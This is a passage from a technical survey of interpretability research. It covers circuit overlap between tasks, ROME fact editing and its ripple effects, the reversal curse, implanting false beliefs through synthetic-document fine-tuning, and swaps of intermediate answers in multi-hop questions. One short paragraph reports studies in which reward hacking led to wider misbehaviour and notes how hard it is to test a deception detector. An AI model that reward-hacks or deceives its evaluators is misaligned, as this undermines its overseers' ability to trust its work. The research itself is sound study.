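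They traced both circuits in GPT-2 Medium by path patching. The circuits share 25 of their 32 distinct heads, a Jaccard index of 0.78. In both tasks, as in GPT-2 small, early heads detect a repeated word (a name, or the object in the question) and late mover heads copy a word to the output. Most of the other seven heads influence which word the movers copy. In the name task, three heads steer the movers away from the repeated name and a fourth lowers that name's logit directly. In the colour task, three different heads send the movers information about which object the question is about.

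Some pairs of tasks overlap less. Merullo and colleagues also traced how the model picks a plausible end year for a war, and only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit were also in the indirect-object circuit.

The researchers got better evidence from an intervention. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. When they forced the four heads from the names task to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The movers also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. Since the researchers chose which colours to suppress, the accuracy does not show that the model could have identified the wrong colours itself. But it does show, as counting shared heads could not, that the movers respond to the same kind of signal in both tasks.

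The number of shared heads also varied between models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, four of the ten most important XL heads for the names task also acted as movers in the colour task.

### Circuits for editing strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested whether circuits can be combined to form larger ones. They trained a small transformer on ten ways of editing a string, such as copying it, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each edit, they learned a mask that keeps some of the network's neuron outputs and replaces the rest with their averages. Training rewarded masks that kept few outputs while the masked network still matched the full model.

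Most pairs of circuits overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet they did worse than other circuits on tasks that were not their own. Scoring whole outputs could also make circuits look more interchangeable than they were. The copying circuit scored 0.64 on swapping, where 1 means a perfect match to the full model, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols.

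Mondorf and colleagues then merged circuits by keeping every output that either mask kept. Neither the circuit for writing a string twice nor the one for reversing it could double a string's last symbol, but the merged circuit did so 78% of the time. They see this as a sign of some modularity. However, the full network could already do this task, and merging restores more of that network. A fair comparison would add as many random outputs to one of the circuits as merging does.

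Merging circuits could also destroy abilities. The circuit for writing a string twice succeeded 86% of the time on its own, but never after it was merged with the swapping circuit. If circuits were independent modules, merging two should have preserved both abilities.

### Six tasks in five models

None of these comparisons shows whether a shared part belongs to an algorithm that two tasks share or is needed for every task. Li and Subramani designed their study to separate these two cases. They tested two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B, on two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They extracted circuits both at the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks and at the level of single MLP neurons.

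They measured three properties:

- **Consistency** is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 24 parts and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, consistency is 87.5% for that prompt.
- **Necessity** compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random set of the same size and mix of parts. If accuracy falls from 100% to 20% without the circuit and to 70% without the random set, necessity is (70 − 20) / 100 = 0.5.
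- **Specificity** compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and 58 points without the others, the gap is 2 points.

| Parts and extraction method | Consistency (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
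| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The first row most undermines inferences from overlap. The same heads and blocks recur from prompt to prompt, and removing them seriously hurts performance, so this circuit would pass the usual tests. But removing the circuit for science questions, for example, hurts addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. The second row is weaker evidence because its circuits mattered little more than random ones. Replacing the removed activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar overall results.

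Neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but few neurons recurred across prompts. Almost none met a stricter threshold of reaching the top 10% on at least 85% of prompts. A neuron-level circuit is therefore specific to its task but does not describe how the model handles most of the task's prompts.

The extraction method affected which circuit was found more than the task did. Li and Subramani ran both methods on the same task, and the resulting circuits of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. The average was 0.56 when they ran integrated gradients on two different tasks.

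This can happen with the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the circuit for one prompt contains 24 of them. Nearly all the components that integrated gradients selected were MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least about 0.85, whatever the tasks are. This also weakens the necessity score for these models, because a circuit that includes most of the MLP blocks leaves few to draw a matching random set from.

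Li and Subramani also tested whether the components that two circuits did not share were specific to one task. For most tasks, removing these components hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when the components found only in its circuit were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

This does not overturn the result about names and colours, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, while most of the parts that recurred across these six tasks were MLP blocks. They also backed up the count with an intervention. On its own, the 78% overlap would be weak evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm.

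### What a shared block leaves open

Two tasks can depend on the same MLP block without sharing an algorithm, just as cutting a computer's power stops both its spreadsheet and its music player even if the two programs share no code. In Gemma 2 2B, each block adds a vector of 2,304 numbers to the residual stream, which leaves room for many directions. One block could write a landmark's city along direction u when the prompt is about landmarks, and the total along an orthogonal direction v when the prompt is an addition problem.

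| Intervention | Question about a landmark's city | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole block's output | Fails | Fails |
| Remove only the part along u | Fails | Unaffected |
| Remove only the part along v | Unaffected | Fails |
| Swap the part along u between two landmark prompts | Answer changes to the other city | Not applicable |

Comparing circuits made of whole blocks can test only the first row, which would be the same if the two tasks used a single state. The other rows show two separate states in one block. Swapping along a direction also tests a state's content, since the new answer has to match the city in the source prompt, while removing the block shows only that something in it was needed.

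This is why a shared state is better evidence than shared machinery. It is also why Feucht and colleagues copied states between the two tasks after finding that Llama adds months and plain numbers in the same layer.

Attention heads can also be shared in more than one sense. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found that all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it contributes little specific to any task. Another directed 34% of its attention to the digits in sums and 47% to the names in the indirect-object task. It may perform one general operation, fetching whatever the task is about, but what it fetches differs between tasks.

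Li and Subramani acknowledge that such reuse might be a strength of the model rather than a failure of the method. A model that applies the same few operations to many problems could generalise better than one with a separate mechanism for each, and those operations would be worth studying in their own right. To support this reading, researchers would still need to show that the shared parts do the same job in each task, as the intervention on the movers did for names and colours.

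### Different parts, same computation

Low overlap is also unreliable evidence that two tasks use different algorithms, because circuits for a single task can differ almost completely. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of connections between components that could do the indirect-object task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. GPT-2 chose the right name every time with either set, even when every other connection was cut. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041.

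Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. Another of their results makes this less certain. When they removed only the first set of connections, accuracy was 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though the network still contained 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections. A set that can do the task in isolation may therefore not do it independently inside the full network.

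Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, held the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contained a sequence of tokens twice, and the model had to copy the token that followed it the first time. The circuits they extracted from five Pythia models were visibly different for rare and common words. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

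As a control, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. The same tests detected two different mechanisms in these networks. This makes the lack of a detected difference between rare and common words more convincing, although the tests could have missed very small effects.

Exchanging parts of circuits reveals partial sharing better than counting them. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared the circuits that vision-language models use to do the same task on text and on images. The two circuits were largely separate, but the parts that process the question and those that produce the answer were interchangeable between formats. Exchanging the parts that process the data did no better than a random baseline.

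High overlap between circuits can be misleading even when both are for the same task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, an automatically extracted circuit contained at least 90% of the components of the indirect-object circuit found by hand, but reproduced none of the full model's performance.

### Choosing the unit

One reply to Li and Subramani is that they measured the wrong components. A whole MLP block is too coarse because it carries many pieces of information at once, and a single neuron may be an arbitrary part of a pattern spread over many neurons. On this view, sparse autoencoder features should be both consistent and specific, since training pushes each feature to represent something in particular.

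An early test on Gemma 2 2B gives little support for this. Features were about as specific as neurons, with an average gap of 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. They were only somewhat more consistent, at 17.3% compared with 9.4%, and most of that gain came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% to 41%. A larger set of features did not raise consistency on the three tasks the researchers rechecked. Circuits of features were about a tenth of the size of circuits of neurons. The researchers tested features in only one model, so the result may not hold in others.

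A list of recurring features can miss features that the answer depends on, as in the indirect-object task. Removing all 256 features that recurred across its prompts caused no new errors. Removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features record the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from prompt to prompt.

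A state can recur even when no single neuron or feature does, so low consistency among neurons does not rule out a shared state. If the state is a direction to which thousands of neurons each contribute a little, a different tenth of them may rank highest on each prompt, and a consensus circuit would leave most of them out. Distributed alignment search could find such a state because it does not need the same neurons to rank highest each time. Li and Subramani say that their findings apply less directly to interventions on directions than to edits of whole components.

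## Changing one stored fact and following its consequences

An intervention on activations lasts for one run, so the researcher has to repeat it for each prompt. A change to the weights persists across prompts, but whether it affects an answer depends on how the network processes the prompt.

An edit can therefore test whether different inputs use the same stored item, which a swap cannot. The invented lookup table for three-letter strings passed the swapping tests because a swap overwrites a state regardless of how the input produced it. An edited weight affects only inputs whose own processing uses it. A teacher would tell Syst from List in the same way, by teaching both that "bat" is now "vat" and checking whether "bed" changes too. If one stored item supplies the Eiffel Tower's city to all twelve questions, a single edit that moves the tower to Rome should change all twelve answers. It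 should also change whatever the model works out from the city, such as the language people speak nearby.

### Tracing a fact to a place

The best-known method of this kind is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to test an idea about where language models keep facts. To find a place to edit, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs:

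1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

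Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this came from the MLP layers, whose outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States near the end of the network at the last token of the prompt also mattered, which is expected because the model computes its prediction from them.

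Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add its memorised properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact.

### Writing a new value

ROME treats W, the second matrix of an MLP layer, as a memory that links keys to values. The key k is the whole list of neuron outputs at the subject's last token, and the value is Wk, the vector that the layer adds to the stream. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method takes three steps:

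1. **Find the key.** Run the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by "Eiffel Tower", and average the neuron outputs at "Tower". Call the result k\*.
2. **Find the value.** Search for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at "Tower". The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
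3. **Change the matrix.** Make the smallest change to W, weighted by how often the layer uses each kind of key, for which Wk\* equals v\*.

The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, of how strongly the neurons respond and which respond together. The added term is "rank-one", meaning that it is one column multiplied by one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this structure can reveal which layer someone has edited.

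For any other key k, the layer's output moves by a fraction (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) of the full change v\* − Wk\*. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. One responds to most landmarks and has an average squared output of 16, and the other responds to little except the Eiffel Tower and averages 1. If C contains only these averages and k\* is (4, 3), the denominator is 16/16 + 9/1 = 10. A text that produces the key (4, 2.8) gets 9.4/10, or 94% of the change. The Louvre, with the key (4, 0), gets 10%. Without C, it would get 16/25, or 64%, because the edit would rely heavily on the neuron that responds to most landmarks.

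### Paraphrases and neighbours

Meng and colleagues tested their edits on a set of false statements called CounterFact. The table gives results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The first two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column shows how often it still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

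| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to produce edits | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. It still gave another physicist, Robert Millikan, the field of astronomy and astrophysics.

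Budding considers the edited MLP module a causal common factor in Davies's sense, because ROME changes nearly every answer about the edited fact and little else.

However, the paraphrase score is weaker evidence than it seems. Attention uses only the current token and earlier ones, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower can be found in" produce exactly the same key at "Tower", whatever the model has memorised. CounterFact's paraphrases put unrelated text before the subject, which changes the key slightly, but they keep the subject's exact wording. They therefore mostly test whether the later layers can use one value with many sentence endings, and hardly test whether different descriptions of the tower retrieve the same stored item.

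A drawback of the shared key is that a question about the tower's height also receives the new value, because it has the same key as a question about the tower's city.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best where that fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, yet editing the usual layers still worked.

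For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit, measured as the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The average edit achieved 99% of the possible rise at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

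Hase and colleagues then redesigned the edits to resemble tracing, for example by erasing a fact or by forcing the right answer from a noisy subject. Even in the most favourable case, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They still think tracing shows where a network carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene.

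Overriding is a serious problem when testing for sharing, because an edit can create the common cause that it seems to reveal. If someone writes "Say 'v' for any 'b' at the start of a word" on the cover of List's notebook, all 25 answers change at once, although the entries inside are as separate as before. Similarly, ROME could install one new item about the Eiffel Tower that overrules twelve old ones. Success on paraphrases would therefore show that one item can control many answers through some place in the network, but not that the original answers came from one item.

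Budding acknowledges that tracing may miss the relevant common factor and that a network may spread such a factor over several layers. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding assesses two intervention methods and still calls the evidence for tacit knowledge promising but preliminary.

### Consequences that do not follow

Changing a model's stored location for a landmark should also change its answers to other questions that depend on that location. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test facts related to an edited one. They counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. The examples below follow an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, and the scores are averages for ROME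 on GPT-2.

| What the test checks | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Facts that should not change | Prince's mother | 37.6% |

Edits did carry over to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", at least 86.8% of the time. A model that simply stored neighbouring facts as separate entries would do badly on the first three tests and well on the fourth. But the edit often damaged facts that had nothing to do with siblings (last row of the table).

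Two-step questions give a similar result. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) took chains of facts that GPT-J could recall one at a time, edited one or more links, and asked questions that needed the whole chain. For example, if the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the edited facts and every link in 84.6% of the chains, but it answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. Before the edits, it had answered 40.5% of the original versions correctly. Letting it write out its reasoning raised the score after editing to 19.9%.

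These models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) ran RippleEdits on Qwen2.5-7B with the same subjects for every method. ROME scored 0.145 and AlphaEdit, a more recent weight-editing method, scored 0.168. Looking up the new fact and putting it in the prompt scored 0.438. Cohen and colleagues had also found that prompting did better. On one set of edits to a 7-billion-weight Llama model, starting the question with "Imagine that" and the new fact scored 82.5%, compared with 48.7% for ROME.

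### Too late in the network

An edit might fail to spread because it is made in the wrong layer. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", a model may have to identify the Burj Khalifa in an earlier layer and look up its country in a later one. If the edit puts the new country in an early layer, the model has already passed that layer by the time it identifies the building.

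He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* by making the same ROME edit at different layers of GPT-J. They edited either the step that identifies the building or the step that gives its country, then asked the two-step question.

| Layers edited | Building edited | Country edited | Correct answers about similar subjects |
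|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The pattern fits the explanation, since early edits work better for the earlier step and late edits work better for the later one. Copying the edit into six layers made the later step ten times as successful as editing only layer 5 did. This is the best evidence that edits fail to spread partly because of the editing method.

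But the gain appeared only when the researchers edited the country, and in that case the right answer to the two-step question is the edited answer. He and colleagues also found that heavily edited models give the new answer regardless of the question, as the last column suggests. A model that outputs "Spain" too readily will therefore be marked correct without having done the reasoning. When the researchers edited the building, the right answer was a country that was not part of the edit, and the six copies did slightly worse than a single edit at layer 5. So part of the 39.8% probably doesn't come from following a chain of facts.

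### Facts that run one way

Some failures appear without direct edits to the weights. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model was right 96.7% of the time when a new question gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description. For facts learned with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

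The researchers saw a similar gap with real facts. GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in training. Models can easily reverse a statement if the original is in the prompt.

A key–value memory would behave this way. The matrix W turns the Eiffel Tower's key into a value for Paris, but nothing in the calculation turns Paris back into the tower. Meng and colleagues noted the same limit in ROME, where changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. In Davies's terms, a network can be causally systematic relative to questions that name the tower without being systematic relative to all questions about the same fact.

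*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test has to use a genuine inverse. "The Louvre is in Paris" does not determine which museum "the museum in Paris" refers to, so a model's failure to name the Louvre would prove little.

Researchers have since found ways round the reversal curse. One, in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), adds a special kind of example to the training data of ordinary language models. Others hide words in the middle of a sentence and train the model to fill them in using the words on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained the second way and found that they could answer a reversed question only if training had made them predict the entity it asks for. Probes and distances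 between activations were consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction, so these models probably store the fact twice even though they pass the behavioural test for a shared fact.

### Beliefs taught by documents

Another way to give a model a false fact is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and news reports written as though the fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and persuasive prompts, using 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

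They used three tests to measure how deeply each method implanted the fact. They gave the model related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged it, for example by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and applied the probes to the implanted fact.

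AlphaEdit did badly on all three tests, and often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others. Prompting affected the related tasks, but the model gave up the belief under pressure. Training on documents usually succeeded on all three tests, though not for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model to pick out implanted falsehoods, also detected most of them but missed the most plausible.

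However, a deeply held belief does not show that the model's answers draw on a shared state. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 training documents per fact, generated from a description that included the fact's implications. They found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the beliefs spread, as we would expect if training stored many of the consequences separately in the weights. But some effects seem too remote to have been learned this way, such as the change in the model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars after it learned the false law of gravity.

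Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, remove this ambiguity. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked place at the start of each document. They then used that place to give the model a fact it had never seen. On simple questions, the model treated such facts as its own knowledge at a rate of 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about implications and on rough estimates, it came close to models trained on documents about that very fact, except when the fact concerned events after the model's training data ended. However, the model was easier to talk out of the belief than those models were.

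No document had described the consequences of these new facts, so the model must have derived them from the one statement in its prompt. Training on documents about a single fact damaged the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, but this method preserved most of that ability.

Beliefs taught by documents can also fail to control behaviour that should depend on them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good conduct. Reward hacking still led to wider misbehaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model trained on such documents may only be playing a role, and that checking whether it believes them is as hard as checking any other belief.

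### Separate entries or a crude edit

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome but the model still gives French as the language spoken nearby, the model may have stored the language separately from the city. Alternatively, it may derive the language from the city, and the edit may have failed to change the state it uses to do so.

The kind of mistake helps to show whether the model stored the language separately or the edit caused damage. If the model had stored the language separately and the edit had not touched it, the answer should still be "French". Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME in each of three models and found that the model had kept its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or wrote something like "unknown". Most of these failures are therefore better evidence of damage than of separate storage. Even an unchanged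 answer is ambiguous, because the old city may survive in a layer that the edit did not reach.

Models also succeed when the new fact is stated in the prompt, which supports the same conclusion. To draw the right inferences from that sentence, a model must be able to combine the new fact with others it knows. But every layer can use a sentence in the prompt at every later token, whereas ROME changes one layer and takes effect mainly at the subject's name. The comparison shows that the model can make the inference, but not that it normally uses one stored fact to do so.

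Slocum and colleagues point out that a single false claim can leave its consequences open. If gravity followed a different law, for example, the year might change length, or some other mechanism might preserve it. Likewise, if an edit places a tower in Rome, the tower may still have been built for a fair in Paris. Some failures on such questions are therefore not mistakes, and a test should cover only consequences that the edit determines.

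A transfer test on the unedited model could separate the two explanations. Researchers would learn a subspace for the city and copy the Colosseum's value into the question about the language near the Eiffel Tower. If the answer becomes "Italian" after the swap but stays "French" after the ROME edit, the model does use the city to find the language, but the edit did not change the city value it uses. If both interventions change the answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" but neither changes the answer about language, separate storage becomes the better explanation.

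## Two-step questions and the intermediate answer

A model that works out some facts from others should be able to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Finding the answer, Austin, takes two steps, and the intermediate answer, Texas, does not appear in the question. Edits to stored facts gave unclear evidence about whether models take such steps, because an edit can damage the model it is meant to test. Replacing the intermediate answer inside an unedited model avoids this problem.

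When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might form an internal state representing Texas and use it to find the capital, or it might have stored "Austin" as the answer to the whole question. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt would not separate these explanations, because both predict "Sacramento". Only the first predicts that the answer will change to "Sacramento" if a researcher leaves the prompt alone and replaces the representation of Texas with that of California in the activations.

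| How the model finds the answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| It forms "Texas" and then looks up the capital | Sacramento |
| It has stored the whole pairing | Austin |
| It does both | Sacramento or Austin, depending on which route is stronger |

A stored pairing may be just an association between two names. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often met her name near "United States" could answer correctly without working out the year. They therefore left out questions whose starting name (here, Johansson's) and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

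### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues ran the Dallas swap on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the features they had trained to imitate its MLP layers. They first drew a diagram of how the features active on the prompt influenced one another and the answer. Because the features imitate Haiku imperfectly, they took the attention patterns from Haiku's own run and added terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then dropped the parts that contributed little, looked at the texts that activate each remaining feature, and sorted the features by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

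In the diagram, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with the capital features to produce "Austin". To check this in Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. Haiku then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

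For the swap, they repeated the analysis on the same question about Oakland and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a stored pairing of Dallas and Austin would still have answered "Austin", so the internal state for Texas helps cause the answer. It is probably not the only cause, because the diagram also contained a shortcut alongside the two steps.

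Swaps also worked with places that were not US states, but these swaps needed a stronger signal. Lindsey and colleagues report them as individual cases and give no success rate.

### Fifty questions in newer models

Anthropic researchers measured a success rate in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream at each layer. To find the direction for "spider", they measure how small changes to the stream affect the model's score for "spider" at the current token and all later ones, then average over a thousand texts. Moving the stream in this direction makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point, though not necessarily next.

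One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". The researchers measured the amounts along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts at every token, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered "6".

The test used 50 two-step questions, each with a replacement chosen at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most probable in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may have memorised those answers, or the two directions may have captured too little of the intermediate state.

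Swaps of the intermediate answer took effect about 17% earlier in the network than direct swaps of the final answer, so the model seems to use the intermediate answer before it has computed the final one. This is evidence against a trivial explanation for the successful swaps, that the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8" and the swap exchanged one final answer for another. If that were the cause, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

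A related experiment tested whether several questions use the same state. The researchers replaced the model's internal state for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. They then tried 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The experiment shows that one state can serve several second steps, but it doesn't show that the model had worked out the state for itself, because the prompts already named the country.

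Models can also do longer calculations in order without writing out the steps. Opus 4.5 answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" correctly with 49. The Jacobian lens ranked 21 top about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the intermediate values mattered at these depths.

To test how much the models depend on such states, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, which covered the most layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less, so the removal did not simply disrupt the models across the board.

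A forum post, *small models have a global workspace*, applied the same approach to much smaller models. GPT-2 with 124 million weights answered only 7 of 90 two-step questions correctly, and swaps changed none of those answers as predicted. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights and no chat training answered 37 correctly, and swaps changed 18 of those as predicted. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model may answer a few two-step questions without using an intermediate state that this method can find.

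### When the intermediate answer appears

Studies of older open models had found weaker evidence for the second step than for the first. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 questions of 52 kinds. One question was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder.

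The first test checked whether the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" favoured Stevie Wonder's name more than it did when the prompt mentioned a different song. It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The second test changed the activation to favour the name more strongly. In 60% of cases, this moved the model's predictions closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

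That last figure adds little, because two unrelated effects would occur together about as often (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). But the results varied widely between kinds of question, and for up to 23% of them Yang and colleagues found both effects more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed a reason why the second step is weak. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer without one of the parts, such as when it also gave "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is". To read a state, they copied it into a prompt that made the model describe what the state represented, and checked whether the description named John Lennon.

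Across six models, this method found the intermediate answer at the last token of "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases. The table gives the average layer at which each answer first appeared. For the questions that a model got wrong, it had answered both steps correctly when asked them separately.

| Model | Total layers | Intermediate answer, question right | Intermediate answer, question wrong | Final answer, question right | Final answer, question wrong |
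|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |

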